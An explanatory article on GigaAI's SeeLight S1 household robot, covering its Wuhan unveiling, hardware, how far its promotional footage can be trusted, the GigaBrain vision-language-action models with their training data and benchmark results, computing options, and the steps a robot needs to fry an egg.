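# SeeLight S1: the household tasks and home-mapping abilities of GigaAI's robot

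## The robot and its unveiling in Wuhan

SeeLight S1 is a household robot with two arms and a wheeled base. The Chinese company GigaAI unveiled it on 20 May 2026 in Optics Valley, a high-technology district of Wuhan, the capital of Hubei province. GigaAI worked on it with the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Centre and the Hubei Humanoid Robotics Industry Alliance. According to eWeek's *China Is Testing Household Humanoid Robots* (2026), GigaAI describes S1 as China's first general-purpose household humanoid. "General-purpose" means that one machine should cook, do the laundry and tidy up, and learn more chores later.

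The word "first" deserves some caution. In *机器人进家*, a July report from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, 胡 (2026) quoted a co-founder of the rival company 未来不远 (Weilai Buyuan) as saying its robots had already gone into more than 500 paying households.

GigaAI, a Beijing company founded in 2023, is valued at more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.5 billion), according to Dou (2026) in *Chinese Embodied AI, Robotics Developer GigaAI Raises USD518 Million Over Three Months*. Its founder and chief executive, Huang Guan, used to run visual perception at Horizon Robotics, which makes chips for self-driving cars. Much of GigaAI's work is on the software that drives robots, and the Wuhan event was partly about that. The other half of the programme, covered in Pandaily's *GigaAI Unveils Physical AGI "Dual Pyramid" System*, was a scheme for getting past the shortage of good training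 data for robots. One of the two pyramids ranks kinds of data, with plentiful internet video at the bottom and scarce recordings from real robots at the top. S1 is one of the devices that collect the scarce kind, according to Machine Heart's *How Data and Algorithms Enable Embodied Intelligence Scaling*, which helps to explain why GigaAI wants the robot in homes while it is still learning.

The Hubei partners also have a stake in the project. The province has set up a 10-billion-yuan investment fund for the humanoid industry. The Innovation Centre agreed in October 2025 to build a training-data facility with GigaAI, and later received the first unit of the company's earlier robot, Maker H01, according to Gasgoo's *GigaAI Begins Large-Scale Deliveries*. The centre's head of operations, Huang Quanzhou, is therefore speaking for a business partner of GigaAI when he praises S1's home trial in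 the press.

### The body

Nearly all the published physical figures for the robot come from one visit. *全国首个家庭通用机器人在武汉开启体验* (武, 2026), a China News Service report, describes the robot at work on 5 June in a 150-square-metre flat in Optics Valley. It is 1.67 metres tall, with a rounded body, and rolls almost silently on a base that takes up less than one square metre of floor. Its arms end in clamp-like grippers instead of fingers. It runs for eight hours on a two-hour charge, a figure that presumably came from the company, since a visiting reporter is unlikely to have timed it.

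The SeeLight S1 is humanoid only from the waist up. It moves on wheels, so it doesn't have to balance on two legs, but it can't climb stairs or cross high thresholds. The grippers matter more for housework, because the robot has to hold a knife, an egg and the hem of a shirt with the same simple pinch.

GigaAI's plans for a successor, SeeLight S2, suggest that S1 is bulky for an ordinary flat and cannot reach a high shelf. 武 reports that the developers want to shrink the base's volume by 60 per cent to suit narrow passages and small flats, lengthen battery life by 70 per cent, and widen the working range by 40 per cent so that the robot can fetch things and wipe windows up to a height of 2.2 metres.

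There is also no public figure for how much S1's arms can lift, which determines whether the robot can carry a full pan or a load of wet washing. When the technology magazine Stuff looked for a specification in June, it found that GigaAI's website did not list S1 at all. The price is also unsettled. GigaAI wants to bring the hardware below 100,000 yuan by June 2027, roughly half the current cost, which suggests that an S1 now costs about 200,000 yuan ($29,000).

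### The film of a day's housework

Most English-language accounts of the launch trace back to a single report in the *South China Morning Post*, which drew on *Changjiang Daily*, a Wuhan newspaper. The chores they list come from footage that GigaAI supplied. tech360.tv's *China Targets Household Chores with New Humanoid Robots* reports that the footage shows S1 chopping vegetables, frying eggs, loading a washing machine, hanging up laundry, making a bed and opening curtains.

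China Daily's *Robot housekeepers set to enter homes in trial* (2026) describes a longer sequence in a company video of one day in a home. S1 makes the bed, warms bread in the microwave, stir-fries tomatoes and eggs, pours milk and puts the food on the table. After the residents leave for work, it loads the washing machine, tidies the bathroom, cleans the toilet and disinfects its grippers with wet wipes. It then hangs out the washing, folds the clothes when they are dry, straightens the sofa and the tea table, feeds the fish and waters the plants. The robot also did at least one of these chores in front of the press. *Robot housekeepers in China set to enter homes in trial* (Chen and Liu, 2026), the same article with a photograph, shows it hanging out clothes at its debut on 20 May.

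Ye Yun, GigaAI's vice-president for research and development, told China Daily that S1 can understand real surroundings "instead of relying on preset routes or rigid scripts". This is the goal of embodied AI, artificial intelligence that perceives and acts in the physical world through a robot body. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, describe the field as a cornerstone of AI's move from cyberspace to physical systems.

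Its standard tool at present is the vision-language-action model, or VLA, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction in ordinary language into movements of the robot's arms and grippers. Engineers train the network on recorded examples of a task instead of programming the gripper's path. How the robot handles an egg therefore depends heavily on the eggs, pans and kitchens in those recordings. GigaBrain is GigaAI's own series of VLA models.

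### What the footage can prove

A genuine, uncut clip of a robot frying an egg proves that the robot has done it at least once. It also shows that the arms are strong and precise enough for the task, and that some form of control, human or automatic, can take the robot through it. A clip can't establish how often the robot would succeed if it tried again.

Roboticists measure this with a success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes the whole task. Suppose a robot succeeds at frying an egg once in five attempts. A crew that films ten attempts has an 89 per cent chance of recording at least one success, and the resulting clip will look just like a clip of a robot that almost never fails. Editing a whole day together widens the gap. The China Daily sequence contains about fourteen separate chores. If each came off nine times in ten, the robot would get through the complete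 list without a failure on only 23 days in a hundred, yet an editor with a few spare takes of each chore could assemble a perfect day every time. (The numbers are invented for the illustration. GigaAI has given no count of attempts for the film, and no success rate for any chore in it.)

The launch coverage mentions no playback-speed label on the footage and no statement from GigaAI about whether it was sped up. Makers often speed up robot footage because the real movements are tedious to watch, and a fair video carries a label such as "4x". The best indication of the robot's real pace comes from the June visit, when an order for bread and microwaved chicken wings took just under eight minutes.

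A film crew can make chores easier for a robot by putting the egg where the gripper will reach for it, clearing the worktop, fixing the lighting and choosing a shirt that folds easily. GigaAI has not described how it prepared the rooms in the video. In *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials*, Shen and Du (2026) call the flat that reporters saw in June a model apartment and write that the robots learned their chores there in less than a month of on-site training. That is quick, but it also means that the robots had practised in the rooms where the visitors watched them.

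This is why researchers value out-of-distribution tests so highly. In these tests, the robot faces objects, rooms or tasks that were absent from its training data. For a household robot, the natural test is in an unfamiliar home. The American company Figure AI published such a test in September 2026. Its robot tried to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes that were not used in its training, and it completed the full task about 56 per cent of the time. *居家机器人，何时进家门？* (苏, 2026) reports that figure and a caution from Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics, who said that it still needed independent verification and that such reliability was well short of commercial use. GigaAI has published nothing comparable for S1.

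Finally, a film can hide a human operator. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot from a distance, usually through its cameras and a set of hand controllers, and on screen the robot can appear autonomous. The technique has legitimate uses. Developers use it to record training examples, and eWeek mentions a San Francisco start-up, Gatsby, that is testing a service in which remote workers take over the robot for tricky jobs. But a teleoperated demonstration doesn't prove that the robot can do the task on its own, because the operator may be making the decisions.

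Zhu Zheng, GigaAI's chief scientist, told Shen and Du that S1 "is not completing pre-written scripts" and that it interprets a request, plans the steps and carries them out itself. Ye told China Daily that the robot completes long chores independently. Both statements describe the robot in general, not how the company shot the video. Denying a script also does not rule out teleoperation, since a teleoperated robot has no script either. A statement that no person controlled the robot at any point in the footage would settle the question, but the launch coverage does not include one.

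The company's video seems to show more than S1 can do reliably. 武 counted seven tasks that the robot could do on its own in early June, including heating food, washing dishes, folding clothes and cleaning a tabletop. Heating food alone involved more than ten steps, each of which took over a thousand rounds of training. The project manager, Shang Dengke, said the team was then teaching S1 to feed goldfish, which it already does in the video. The footage need not be faked, because a robot can complete a task once on camera long before it can do it reliably.

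At the Shanghai conference, 胡 watched a robot from the company Qianxun put a cola in the refrigerator and a prop bowl in the dishwasher after being told to tidy the living room. Staff from Qianxun and another exhibitor, Fourier, said that their housework displays were only demonstrations and that their companies had no plans to enter homes for now. GigaAI has committed to more than demonstrations, with an order for 100 robots in Wuhan housing.

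### Names and titles in the coverage

Shiguang S1 and SeeLight S1 are the same robot. Shiguang (拾光) combines the characters for "pick up" and "light", and it sounds the same as the Chinese word for time. In 今日热点网's *媒体聚焦丨红星美凯龙携手拾光 SeeLight，让通用机器人离“家”更近一步* (2026), a promotional text, the company explains the pun as a wish that families may pick up again the time that housework has used up. SeeLight is the English name of the brand, which is GigaAI's sub-brand for household robots. People in the Wuhan flat addressed the robot as Xiaoguang, "little light".

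Reports are less consistent about the maker's name. Gizmochina (2026) and Homecrux call the company "GigaBrain", which is the name of its AI models. Kowal (2026), in *Chińczycy wiedzą, czego oczekujemy od robotów*, credits the robot to AgiBot, a different Chinese manufacturer. China Daily calls the maker Hubei Giga World Robot Co, and *Wuhan debuts Shiguang S1 home humanoid robot* (2026) calls it Hubei Jijia Shijie Robotics. These last two look like a translation and a transliteration of the name of GigaAI's Hubei company, since GigaAI is called Jijia Shijie in Chinese.

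Zhu Zheng is a co-founder of GigaAI, its chief scientist and the chief executive of the SeeLight brand. Huang Guan runs GigaAI itself. Both tech360.tv and eWeek mistakenly call Zhu the chief executive of GigaAI. The error is minor, but it makes Zhu's forecasts on price and timing look like statements from the head of the whole company.

### Maker H01 and the unnamed model

Before S1, GigaAI made a wheeled humanoid called Maker H01, which it presented in November 2025 and first shipped about two months later. According to Gasgoo, H01 was meant for industrial, commercial and domestic use. Dou now describes H01 as the industrial robot and S1 as the home robot, and reports an agreement to use H01 to unload boxes and move goods in a Chinese car group's factories.

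Stuff called the older H01 "extremely similar-looking" to S1. *Maker H01*, a directory entry on chipsilicon.pages.dev, lists H01 as having two arms with seven joints each and a base that can drive in any direction at up to 1.5 metres per second. GigaAI has not said whether S1 has the same arms, cameras and motors.

The hardware matters because GigaAI's published test results come from robots other than S1. A VLA learns to control a particular body using cameras in particular positions. If another robot has slightly longer arms or a slightly lower camera, movements that worked on the first robot can miss until engineers retrain the model. A success rate from another robot, even one that looks as similar as H01, is good evidence that GigaAI's method can produce a skill, but weaker evidence of how often S1 would succeed at it in someone's kitchen.

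GigaAI has not said which version of GigaBrain controlled S1 at the unveiling. It was probably not GigaBrain-1, which the company said at the time was due in the third quarter of 2026. Machine Heart lists two earlier lines, the GigaBrain-0 series and GigaBrain-0.5M, which adds learning from the robot's own experience. S1 most likely ran one of these, perhaps with extra training on the chores in the film.

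## How GigaAI's model turns a spoken request into movement

Shen and Du report that S1 carried out the order "Xiaoguang, please prepare breakfast" during the June visit to the Wuhan flat. The order doesn't specify any objects, places or movements, but the motors in a robot's arms need new target positions dozens of times a second. GigaAI's software has to supply all of these.

*GigaBrain-0.7* (Ye, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest public account of how the model turns a spoken request into movement. The paper came out in August, so an earlier version of the model probably made that breakfast. GigaAI ran the paper's robot tests on Maker H01 and on a pair of low-cost tabletop arms, AgileX PiPER, and published none on S1.

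The system in the paper takes written text as input, so S1 must have a separate speech recogniser to transcribe the spoken request. GigaAI has not described this recogniser. The text then passes through three neural networks, which GigaAI numbers out of order. System 2 plans, System 3 predicts, and System 1 moves the arms.

### System 2 names the next step

System 2 is a vision-language model, a network that takes in images and text and produces text. GigaAI built it from PaliGemma 2, a Google model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers set during training).

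The System 2 network receives the camera images and the request, writes a short description of the scene, and names one subtask. In the paper's example, given the instruction "hang the item on the hanger", it describes hats and bags in view and outputs "pick up the red hat". To illustrate with invented outputs, the breakfast order might produce "pick up the bread" and, some seconds later, "open the microwave door". Because System 2 names only the immediate step and bases it on the current images, it can in principle change course if the bread falls on the floor.

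The network learned from recordings with two labels, one for the whole task and one for the subtask at each moment. An AI model cut the videos into subtasks and labelled them, and people corrected the unclear cases. In some of the training, GigaAI gave the network both labels, and it only had to produce the movement. In the rest, the network received only the overall task and had to produce the subtask before the movement.

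The request "prepare breakfast" doesn't specify bread or chicken. S1 could have connected the request to those foods through PaliGemma's general training, but the team had also trained it to heat food in that flat, so the request may simply have triggered a routine the robot had practised many times.

### System 3 predicts the result

The subtask goes next to System 3, a world model with 5 billion parameters. It was developed from GigaWorld-1, which GigaAI released with Tsinghua University, according to Securities Times' *极佳视界联合清华大学发布具身世界模型GigaWorld-1*. System 3 takes the current camera view, the positions of the robot's joints and the subtask, and generates a short video of what should happen next. It keeps only the last frame, called a subgoal image in the paper. For "pick up the bread", the image would show the bread between the gripper's jaws. This narrows down where to grip the loaf,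 which the words don't specify.

System 3 also estimates progress, as a single number V for how far the subtask has got. During training, GigaAI compares V at two moments in each stretch of movement and attaches a tag:

A = 1 if V(later) − V(now) > 0, and otherwise A = 0

The tags let System 1 learn which movements help and which don't. In one illustration, a robot drops the lid of a box, and the predicted advantage falls sharply, then rises again as the robot recovers the lid.

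When the robot is working, the software always sets the tag to 1, which steers System 1 towards the kind of movement that made progress in training. This mechanism does not monitor the robot and veto bad movements. Ye and colleagues state that the system does not score or choose between candidate movements.

System 1 can also work without these hints. During task-specific training, GigaAI randomly withheld the subgoal image from half of the examples and the progress tag from 15 per cent, so about one example in thirteen had neither. Working without hints could matter on a household robot, because the world model is the largest of the three networks and the first candidate for removal if computing power is short.

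### System 1 produces the movement

System 1 joins another 3-billion-parameter PaliGemma 2 network to a 0.5-billion-parameter "action expert". It takes in the camera images, a short visual memory of the preceding frames, the subtask, the joint positions, System 3's hints and a code for the type of robot. It outputs an action chunk, a short sequence of movements that the robot carries out while the software prepares the next chunk.

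Hugging Face's *GigaBrain-0.7 · 3.5B vision-language-action model* is an online demonstration with no robot attached. The model takes three camera views, an instruction and the current joint readings, and returns a chunk of 50 steps for 14 joints and grippers. At 30 steps a second, a chunk covers about 1.7 seconds of movement. These settings are for a two-armed AgileX robot. S1's chunks may have a different length, and must include its wheels if the same network drives them. If they also lasted 1.7 seconds, an eight-minute breakfast would take about 280 chunks.

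System 1 takes 0.221 seconds to produce a chunk, on hardware that the paper does not name. In the design GigaAI chose, the action expert uses the larger network's intermediate results at every layer. An alternative that used only the final layer took 0.073 seconds, but success fell from 88 to 40 per cent at picking fruit and from 50 to 20 per cent at clearing a desk. The paper does not say which robot was used for this comparison.

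### Flow matching

Training System 1 to output a single movement, and penalising its distance from the recorded one, would fail when people do the same thing in two ways. Suppose half of the recordings show the gripper going around a cup on the left, at −0.30 on some scale, and half on the right, at +0.30. The single output with the smallest average error is 0, which would send the gripper straight into the cup.

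GigaAI uses flow matching instead, a method that trains the network to turn random noise into a movement by degrees. In training, the software takes a recorded movement *a* and some random noise *ε*, and mixes them:

x = τa + (1 − τ)ε

The mixing weight τ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at 1 it is the recorded movement. The network v receives the mixture, the weight and the context c (images, subtask and so on), and has to output the "flow", which is the direction from the noise to the movement, a − ε. Training reduces the average of this error:

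‖v(x, c, τ) − (a − ε)‖²

In an example with one joint, the recorded movement is 0.30, the noise is −0.50 and the mixing weight is 0.25. The mixture is 0.25 × 0.30 + 0.75 × (−0.50) = −0.30. The network should output a flow of 0.30 − (−0.50) = 0.80. Following this flow from −0.30 for the remaining 0.75 of the way adds 0.60, which gives the recorded movement of 0.30.

In the kitchen, the software has no recorded movement to aim at. It starts from pure noise, gets a flow from the network, shifts the numbers a little way along it, and repeats until τ reaches 1. In the cup example, the first flow points roughly towards the middle. Once the numbers drift to one side, later flows move them further that way, so the gripper passes the cup cleanly on the left or right. For a real chunk, the software adjusts all the numbers together so that the two arms' movements fit each other.

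### Soft knowledge insulation

PaliGemma 2 comes with a lot of knowledge about objects and words, and training it to move a robot can damage that knowledge. Networks learn through gradients, which are small corrections to each parameter that reduce the error. Early in training, the action expert is close to random, and the corrections it passes back to PaliGemma 2 can overwrite what that network had learned about objects such as spoons and cups.

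One remedy, which GigaAI used in its first model, is to block the action expert's corrections completely before they reach the vision-language part. GigaBrain-0.7 lets a fraction α of them through, and Ye and colleagues call this soft knowledge insulation:

correction to the vision-language part = correction from text training + α × correction from movement training, with 0 < α < 1

The paper gives no value for α, but as a made-up example, if a movement error called for a change of 0.010 and α were 0.1, the vision-language part would change by 0.001. The action expert always gets the full correction. The argument for letting some of the correction through to the vision-language part is that controlling a gripper depends on visual details, such as the exact edge of a handle, that hardly matter for describing a picture. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't compare soft insulation with full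 insulation, so nobody outside GigaAI can tell how much it helps.

### What the training data contain

GigaBrain-0.7 learned from about 37,257 hours of recorded or generated activity, which would take more than four years to watch without a break.

| Source | Hours | Share | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real robots | 20,536 | 55% | Recordings from 16 types of robot |
| Handheld grippers | 8,252 | 22% | People doing tasks with a camera-equipped gripper in the hand |
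| World model | 4,153 | 11% | Generated variations on real recordings |
| First-person video | 2,862 | 8% | Human hands at work |
| Simulation | 1,454 | 4% | Robots in a physics simulator |

The network is also trained on about 272 million image-and-text examples, which maintain its general ability to recognise objects and judge where they are.

Maker H01 accounts for 44 per cent of the real-robot frames, far more than any other machine. GigaAI also converted the handheld recordings to the position of H01's gripper and checked a sample by replaying them on a real robot. S1 is not among the 16 robot types, even though GigaAI counts it among its data-collecting devices. Either the recordings from S1 came too late for this model or the company files them under another name.

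*GigaBrain-0* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic method for producing the generated hours. A video model redraws a real recording about ten times with different materials, colours and lighting but the same movement, so a robot that has only handled a white bowl on a pale table can also practise with a blue one on dark wood. The same software can redraw a scene from a new camera position, or replace human hands in a video with robot arms. GigaAI tested the change of camera position by training a model to clear a table with 50 demonstrations from a single viewpoint. Its success rate across nine viewpoints, with five attempts at each, rose above 80 per cent once 90 per cent of the training examples were redrawn. The test probably used PiPER arms, as the paper's main table-clearing trial did. It is directly relevant to S1 because S1's cameras may sit at a different height from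 H01's.

The GigaBrain-0.5 model of February 2026 was trained on over 10,000 hours of data. A world model generated more than 6,000 of those hours, and about 4,000 came from real robots. By August the generated share had dropped from roughly 60 per cent to 11 because GigaAI had collected much more real data. For GigaBrain-3, the company plans to use 10 million hours of video and a million hours of data that include actions, according to Machine Heart.

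### From GigaBrain-0 to GigaBrain-0.7

The first model, GigaBrain-0, appeared in October 2025 and already had PaliGemma 2 and a flow-matching action expert. According to GigaAI's comparison, besides the redrawn videos, it had two features that its American rival at the time, Physical Intelligence's pi-0, lacked. It used depth images, which record how far away each point in the scene is, and it wrote out reasoning steps before moving, naming the next subgoal and marking ten points on the camera image for the gripper's path.

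In *GigaBrain-0.5M*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) made depth and the ten-point path optional. The world model, which had previously only produced training data, now also gave the robot predictions of the coming seconds and an estimate of how well the task was going. At packing boxes with PiPER arms, this version did about 30 percentage points better than one that received the estimate but not the predictions. It also had a fast mode that skipped the world model.

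In their introduction, Wang and colleagues describe all 10,000 hours of training data as "real-world", but their breakdown shows that most of it was generated. This careless claim is a reason to check GigaAI's summaries against its tables.

The same paper includes one of the few results from outside the company. RoboChallenge, a public platform with 20 robots, tests models on 30 standard tasks. In February an intermediate version, GigaBrain-0.1, led the platform's ranking with an average success rate of 51.67 per cent, against 42.67 per cent for pi-0.5, the successor to pi-0. The robots were of four types commonly used in research, none made by GigaAI.

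GigaBrain-0.7 then split the work between the three systems and used more than three times as much data. GigaAI has also used reinforcement learning, in which a robot improves through its own attempts, to help a robot succeed more often at an industrial assembly job. GigaAI's *GigaBrain-0.7-3.5B-Base* (2026) makes the 3.5-billion-parameter network public, so other laboratories can download it and test it on their own robots. It is the same size as System 1 without the world model.

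### How well Maker H01 follows instructions

GigaAI tested whether H01 follows instructions when it has several objects to choose from. Two of the six tasks tested colour, two tested the kind of object, and two tested direction, such as taking the fork on the left of the plate. The company first trained every model on demonstrations of the tasks. A trial counted as a success only if the robot handled the right object.

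| Task on Maker H01 | GigaBrain-0.7 | pi-0.5 | GigaBrain-0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the button of the named colour | 100% | 66.7% | 44.4% |
| Grasp the spoon of the named colour | 56.3% | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| Move the named bowl | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Move the named tableware | 61.1% | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Move the fork on the named side | 87.5% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| Move the block on the named side | 100% | 100% | 100% |
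| Average | 84.2% | 75.2% | 69.6% |

Ye and colleagues report "typically 10–20" trials for each configuration, so a single attempt can change a result by five to ten points. The spoon test probably had more trials, since 34.4 per cent fits 11 successes in 32. Nearly all of GigaBrain-0.7's lead over pi-0.5 comes from the button and spoon tests, and pi-0.5 was slightly better with tableware. GigaBrain-0.7 is probably better at following instructions on H01, but a nine-point gap on six tasks that the company chose is modest evidence.

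For a household, the spoon task is the most informative result in the table. Even after practice, H01 failed to pick up the right spoon in more than 40% of attempts. The published figures do not separate wrong choices from failed grasps, and a thin spoon lying flat is hard to grip. PiPER arms with the same model succeeded at the spoon task every time, which suggests that grasping was the bigger problem.

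A second test on H01 measured what System 3 adds. System 1 succeeded at sorting cubes 40 per cent of the time without any hints, 50 per cent with the subgoal image, 45 per cent with the progress tag and 55 per cent with both. If there were 20 trials per version, as these round figures suggest, the full system succeeded 11 times and System 1 alone 8 times, a difference that could easily be luck. The rise in a score for partial completion, from 55.0 to 87.5 per cent, is more persuasive. So are the results for gift wrapping on PiPER-X arms, where success rose from zero without hints to 20 per cent with the image, 60 per cent with the progress tag and 80 per cent with both.

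In a broader comparison of models on H01 elsewhere in the paper, GigaBrain-0.7 sorted cubes with a success rate of 41.7 per cent, almost the same as System 1 alone. That comparison, which also produced the H01 figures for food and dishes, may therefore have left System 3 out. PiPER arms with the same model scored 95 per cent at cube sorting in that comparison. The two robots differed by more than 50 points on a task of the same name, which is a good reason not to treat H01's scores as forecasts for S1.

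### On the robot or on a remote machine

A robot that runs its model "onboard" does the computing inside its own body, rather than sending camera images to a bigger computer in the next room or a data centre and receiving movement commands back. GigaAI's 2025 paper gives speed and privacy as reasons for running the model onboard. Privacy is a serious concern for a machine that films people's bedrooms and bathrooms.

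The company has shown that a small model can run onboard. GigaBrain-0-Small has 402 million parameters and runs on a Jetson AGX Orin, a compact Nvidia computer for robots. It produced a chunk of actions in 0.13 seconds using 1.9 gigabytes of memory, while pi-0 needed 1.28 seconds and 17.5 gigabytes on the same computer. Both models had an 80 per cent success rate at clearing a table with an AgiBot G1, another wheeled humanoid. But this was a single task, and GigaAI had trained both models on a thousand examples of it.

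System 1 of GigaBrain-0.7 is almost nine times the size of that small model. Systems 1, 2 and 3 total 8.5 billion parameters if Systems 1 and 2 share one copy of PaliGemma 2, and 11.5 billion if they don't. The paper is unclear about whether they share a copy, though GigaAI trained the two systems together.

In *Offload or Overload*, Pohland, Foukas and colleagues (2026) tested pi-0.5 on different computers. The model is about the size of System 1 and also joins a PaliGemma network to a small action expert. Two cheap SO-101 arms had 70 seconds to pass a roll of tape from one gripper to the other and put it in a box, and the researchers ran the task 20 times on each computer. On an A100, a data-centre processor, the model produced each chunk of movements in about 60 milliseconds, and the arms succeeded 80 per cent of the time. On a Jetson Thor, a larger robot computer than the Orin, it took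 144 milliseconds and the arms did equally well. On the Orin it took 440 milliseconds, and success fell to 30 per cent. The arms kept running out of movements before the next chunk was ready, so they stopped and started, and the jerks made them miss or drop the tape.

GigaBrain-0.7's System 1 alone takes 221 milliseconds, which is between the Thor's time and the Orin's. A world model adds to that delay, and the one in GigaBrain-0.5M took a quarter of a second per prediction on an A800, another data-centre processor. A home robot also has to map rooms and avoid obstacles while it works. Pohland and colleagues found that a full set of programs for such tasks needed about 50 gigabytes of memory, more than the 32 in their Orin. Powerful onboard computers also drain the battery, and the researchers estimated that moving the computing off the robot would let their Stretch 3 run for several more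 hours.

Remote computing also has drawbacks. On a desktop-sized machine, an extra network delay averaging 10 milliseconds each way lowered success at the tape task from 80 to 70 per cent, although a faster processor made up the loss. Lossless video from three cameras took about 100 megabits a second of upload capacity, more than many home connections offer. Lossy compression, which saves capacity by discarding detail, made the arms less accurate. However, remote computing could save money for a company with a hundred robots in use, because one A100 could serve four robots at a time, each with about the same delay as if it had its own Thor.

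GigaAI has not published which computer S1 carries, or whether the robots in Wuhan depend on a remote one. But in September it signed a partnership with the chip company D-Robotics, according to Gasgoo's *D-Robotics and GiGAAI Enter Strategic Partnership* (2026). The two companies want to run GigaBrain-0.7 in the Maker and S1 robots on D-Robotics' RDK S600, a robot computer that can perform 560 trillion simple operations a second. The work includes quantisation, which means storing each parameter with fewer digits. At the usual 16 bits, the parameters of System 1 fill 7 gigabytes. At 4 bits they would fit into less than 2, usually with some loss of accuracy.

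In the partners' design, GigaBrain runs on the robot, where it interprets requests, splits them into steps and makes decisions. The world model provides a virtual training ground and learns from failures, which seems like work for a data centre. If GigaAI builds it that way, S1 would move without a new prediction from System 3 for every subtask. The conversion was still a plan in September, months after the first robots went into homes. Those robots must therefore have been running either a smaller model onboard or a large one on another computer, possibly over the internet. If they relied on an internet connection, a Wi-Fi failure could stop the robot in the middle of a chore.

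## Frying eggs and preparing meals

Frying an egg is one of the most demanding chores in GigaAI's May film, and probably the most dangerous one for a robot to abandon halfway. If the robot pauses, the egg goes on cooking in the hot pan, whereas a half-folded shirt stays as it is.

In the film, S1 cooked fried eggs according to eWeek, and stir-fried tomatoes and eggs according to China Daily. The two outlets may well be describing the same dish. To make stir-fried tomatoes and eggs, the cook beats the eggs, scrambles them in hot oil and mixes them with chunks of tomato. Clumsy handling that would ruin a fried egg does little harm to this dish, because the cook doesn't have to keep a yolk whole or turn an egg over.

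The two accounts support only the claim that S1 cut vegetables, cooked eggs in a pan and brought food to the table. Neither mentions the robot cracking an egg, pouring oil, switching on the hob or deciding that the food was ready. It may have done all of this, or a person may have beaten the eggs and heated the pan beforehand.

The breakfast reporters saw in June needed no stove, and 武 does not mention frying among the tasks S1 could do alone at the time.

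Chopping is hard for a robot because one gripper has to stop the tomato from rolling while the other holds the knife between two jaws, where the handle can twist when the blade meets resistance. The robot also has to see how big the pieces are, but this is easier. In *AI进厨房 能炒出有烟火气的菜吗？* (诸, 2026), a reporter cooks tomatoes and eggs while wearing AI glasses made by the appliance company Robam. The glasses recognised the ingredients on the chopping board, displayed the recipe and warned the reporter, who was cutting by hand, to cut the tomato smaller.

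### The steps in frying an egg

The robot's cameras must first locate the egg to within a few millimetres, because a jaw that touches it off-centre can send it rolling. A pale egg is hard to see on a pale worktop, and in a carton the neighbouring eggs leave little room for the jaws.

Holding the egg takes less force than people might expect. Friction from the two jaws has to support its weight:

2μF ≥ mg

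A 60-gram egg weighs about 0.6 newtons. If the coefficient of friction between jaw and shell is 0.5, each of the gripper's two jaws needs to press with only 0.6 newtons to hold the egg, while crushing it between flat plates usually takes around 30. Controlling that force is difficult because GigaBrain outputs positions, not forces, and eggs from one box can differ in width by a few millimetres. If GigaBrain sets the jaws to the width of a small egg when they are holding a large one, the motors keep squeezing until the shell breaks or the motors reach their force limit.

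A touch sensor in the gripper could detect this in time. But a roboticist interviewed by Scientific American said touch sensors were much less advanced than cameras, and more expensive and delicate. The American companies Physical Intelligence and Sunday Robotics put a camera on the robot's wrist instead, so that the robot can judge force from how much things bend. This worked better than the roboticist expected for spreading peanut butter on bread. An eggshell hardly bends before it breaks, so the robot would have to judge force from how much the rubber on its gripper bends. GigaAI has not said whether S1 has wrist cameras or touch sensors.

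Cracking the egg leaves the least room for error. The robot must tap hard enough to break the shell, but not so hard that pieces fall in the pan. A shell breaks in far less time than GigaBrain-0.7 needs to produce a new chunk of movements, so the model can't correct a bad tap and has to learn the right speed from practice. The robot must then pull the halves apart over the pan, which probably takes both arms because it has clamps instead of thumbs.

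*Humanoid Robot Price Break* mentions demonstration videos in which the Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid, also cracks eggs, though its operators can also direct it with a radio controller. A machine built only for eggs has an easier job, because it can hold each egg in the same place before cracking it. In July 2026 the start-up Cheffy was raising money for EGOR, a $400 device that it promises will crack eggs without dropping any shell and cook them in seven ways. *The Robot Revolution Gets Its Own Juicero* (Dellinger, 2026) notes that EGOR can't scramble eggs, so it couldn't make the egg part of S1's dish.

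At the stove, the robot has to read the hob's setting, estimate the pan's temperature and, if the pan is light, hold the handle with one arm while it stirs with the other so that the pan doesn't slide. Egg sticks to a pan that is too cool, and overheated oil smokes. GigaBrain-0.7's listed inputs include no temperature readings. If S1's model is similar, it has to estimate the heat from how the oil and egg look, and steam and spatter may obscure the camera's view.

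A cook can judge mostly by sight when an egg is done, since the white turns from clear to opaque. Dedicated cooking machines often measure temperature as well. The AIChef Ultra, a $3,999 automatic cooker, has a camera to recognise ingredients and more than ten temperature sensors around its tray, according to *wan AIChef Ultra cooking system*. CloudChef, a company that automates commercial kitchens, also uses thermal sensing. No large collection of thermal cooking recordings exists online, so CloudChef collected sensor data from hundreds of thousands of meals in working kitchens, according to an account of a 2025 talk by AI Engineer, a conference organiser.

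A pan of eggs also looks much the same after the tenth stir as after the fifth, so a model that sees only the current image can lose track of its progress. Ye and colleagues describe a robot that kept repeating one action when it had no visual memory, but moved on to the next stage when it had access to recent frames. They give no success rates for this comparison, but it suggests why GigaBrain-0.7's short memory would be useful at a stove.

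To serve a fried egg, the robot has to slide a spatula under it. The egg is soft and slippery, and the robot's cameras can't see its underside. The robot can easily tear the white, break the yolk or miss the plate. Stir-fried eggs are simpler to serve because a robot that can lift and tilt the pan can tip them out.

### Food and dishes on Maker H01

The nearest measurements to these steps come from Maker H01 after post-training, meaning further training on demonstrations of each task.

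| Task on Maker H01 | GigaBrain-0.7 | pi-0.5 | GigaBrain-0.1 | Fewest trials per model that fit the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food preparation and heating | 85% | 50% | 40% | 20 |
| Dish cleanup and washing | 100% | 40% | 50% | 10 |
| Rice sweeping | 45.8% | 25% | 25% | 24 |
| Tableware arranging | 75.6% | 51.1% | 45.6% | 90 |

The last column is an estimate based on the percentages and the assumption that every model had the same number of attempts at a given task. Ninety trials is far above the paper's usual 10 to 20, so GigaAI may have counted individual pieces of tableware instead of whole table settings.

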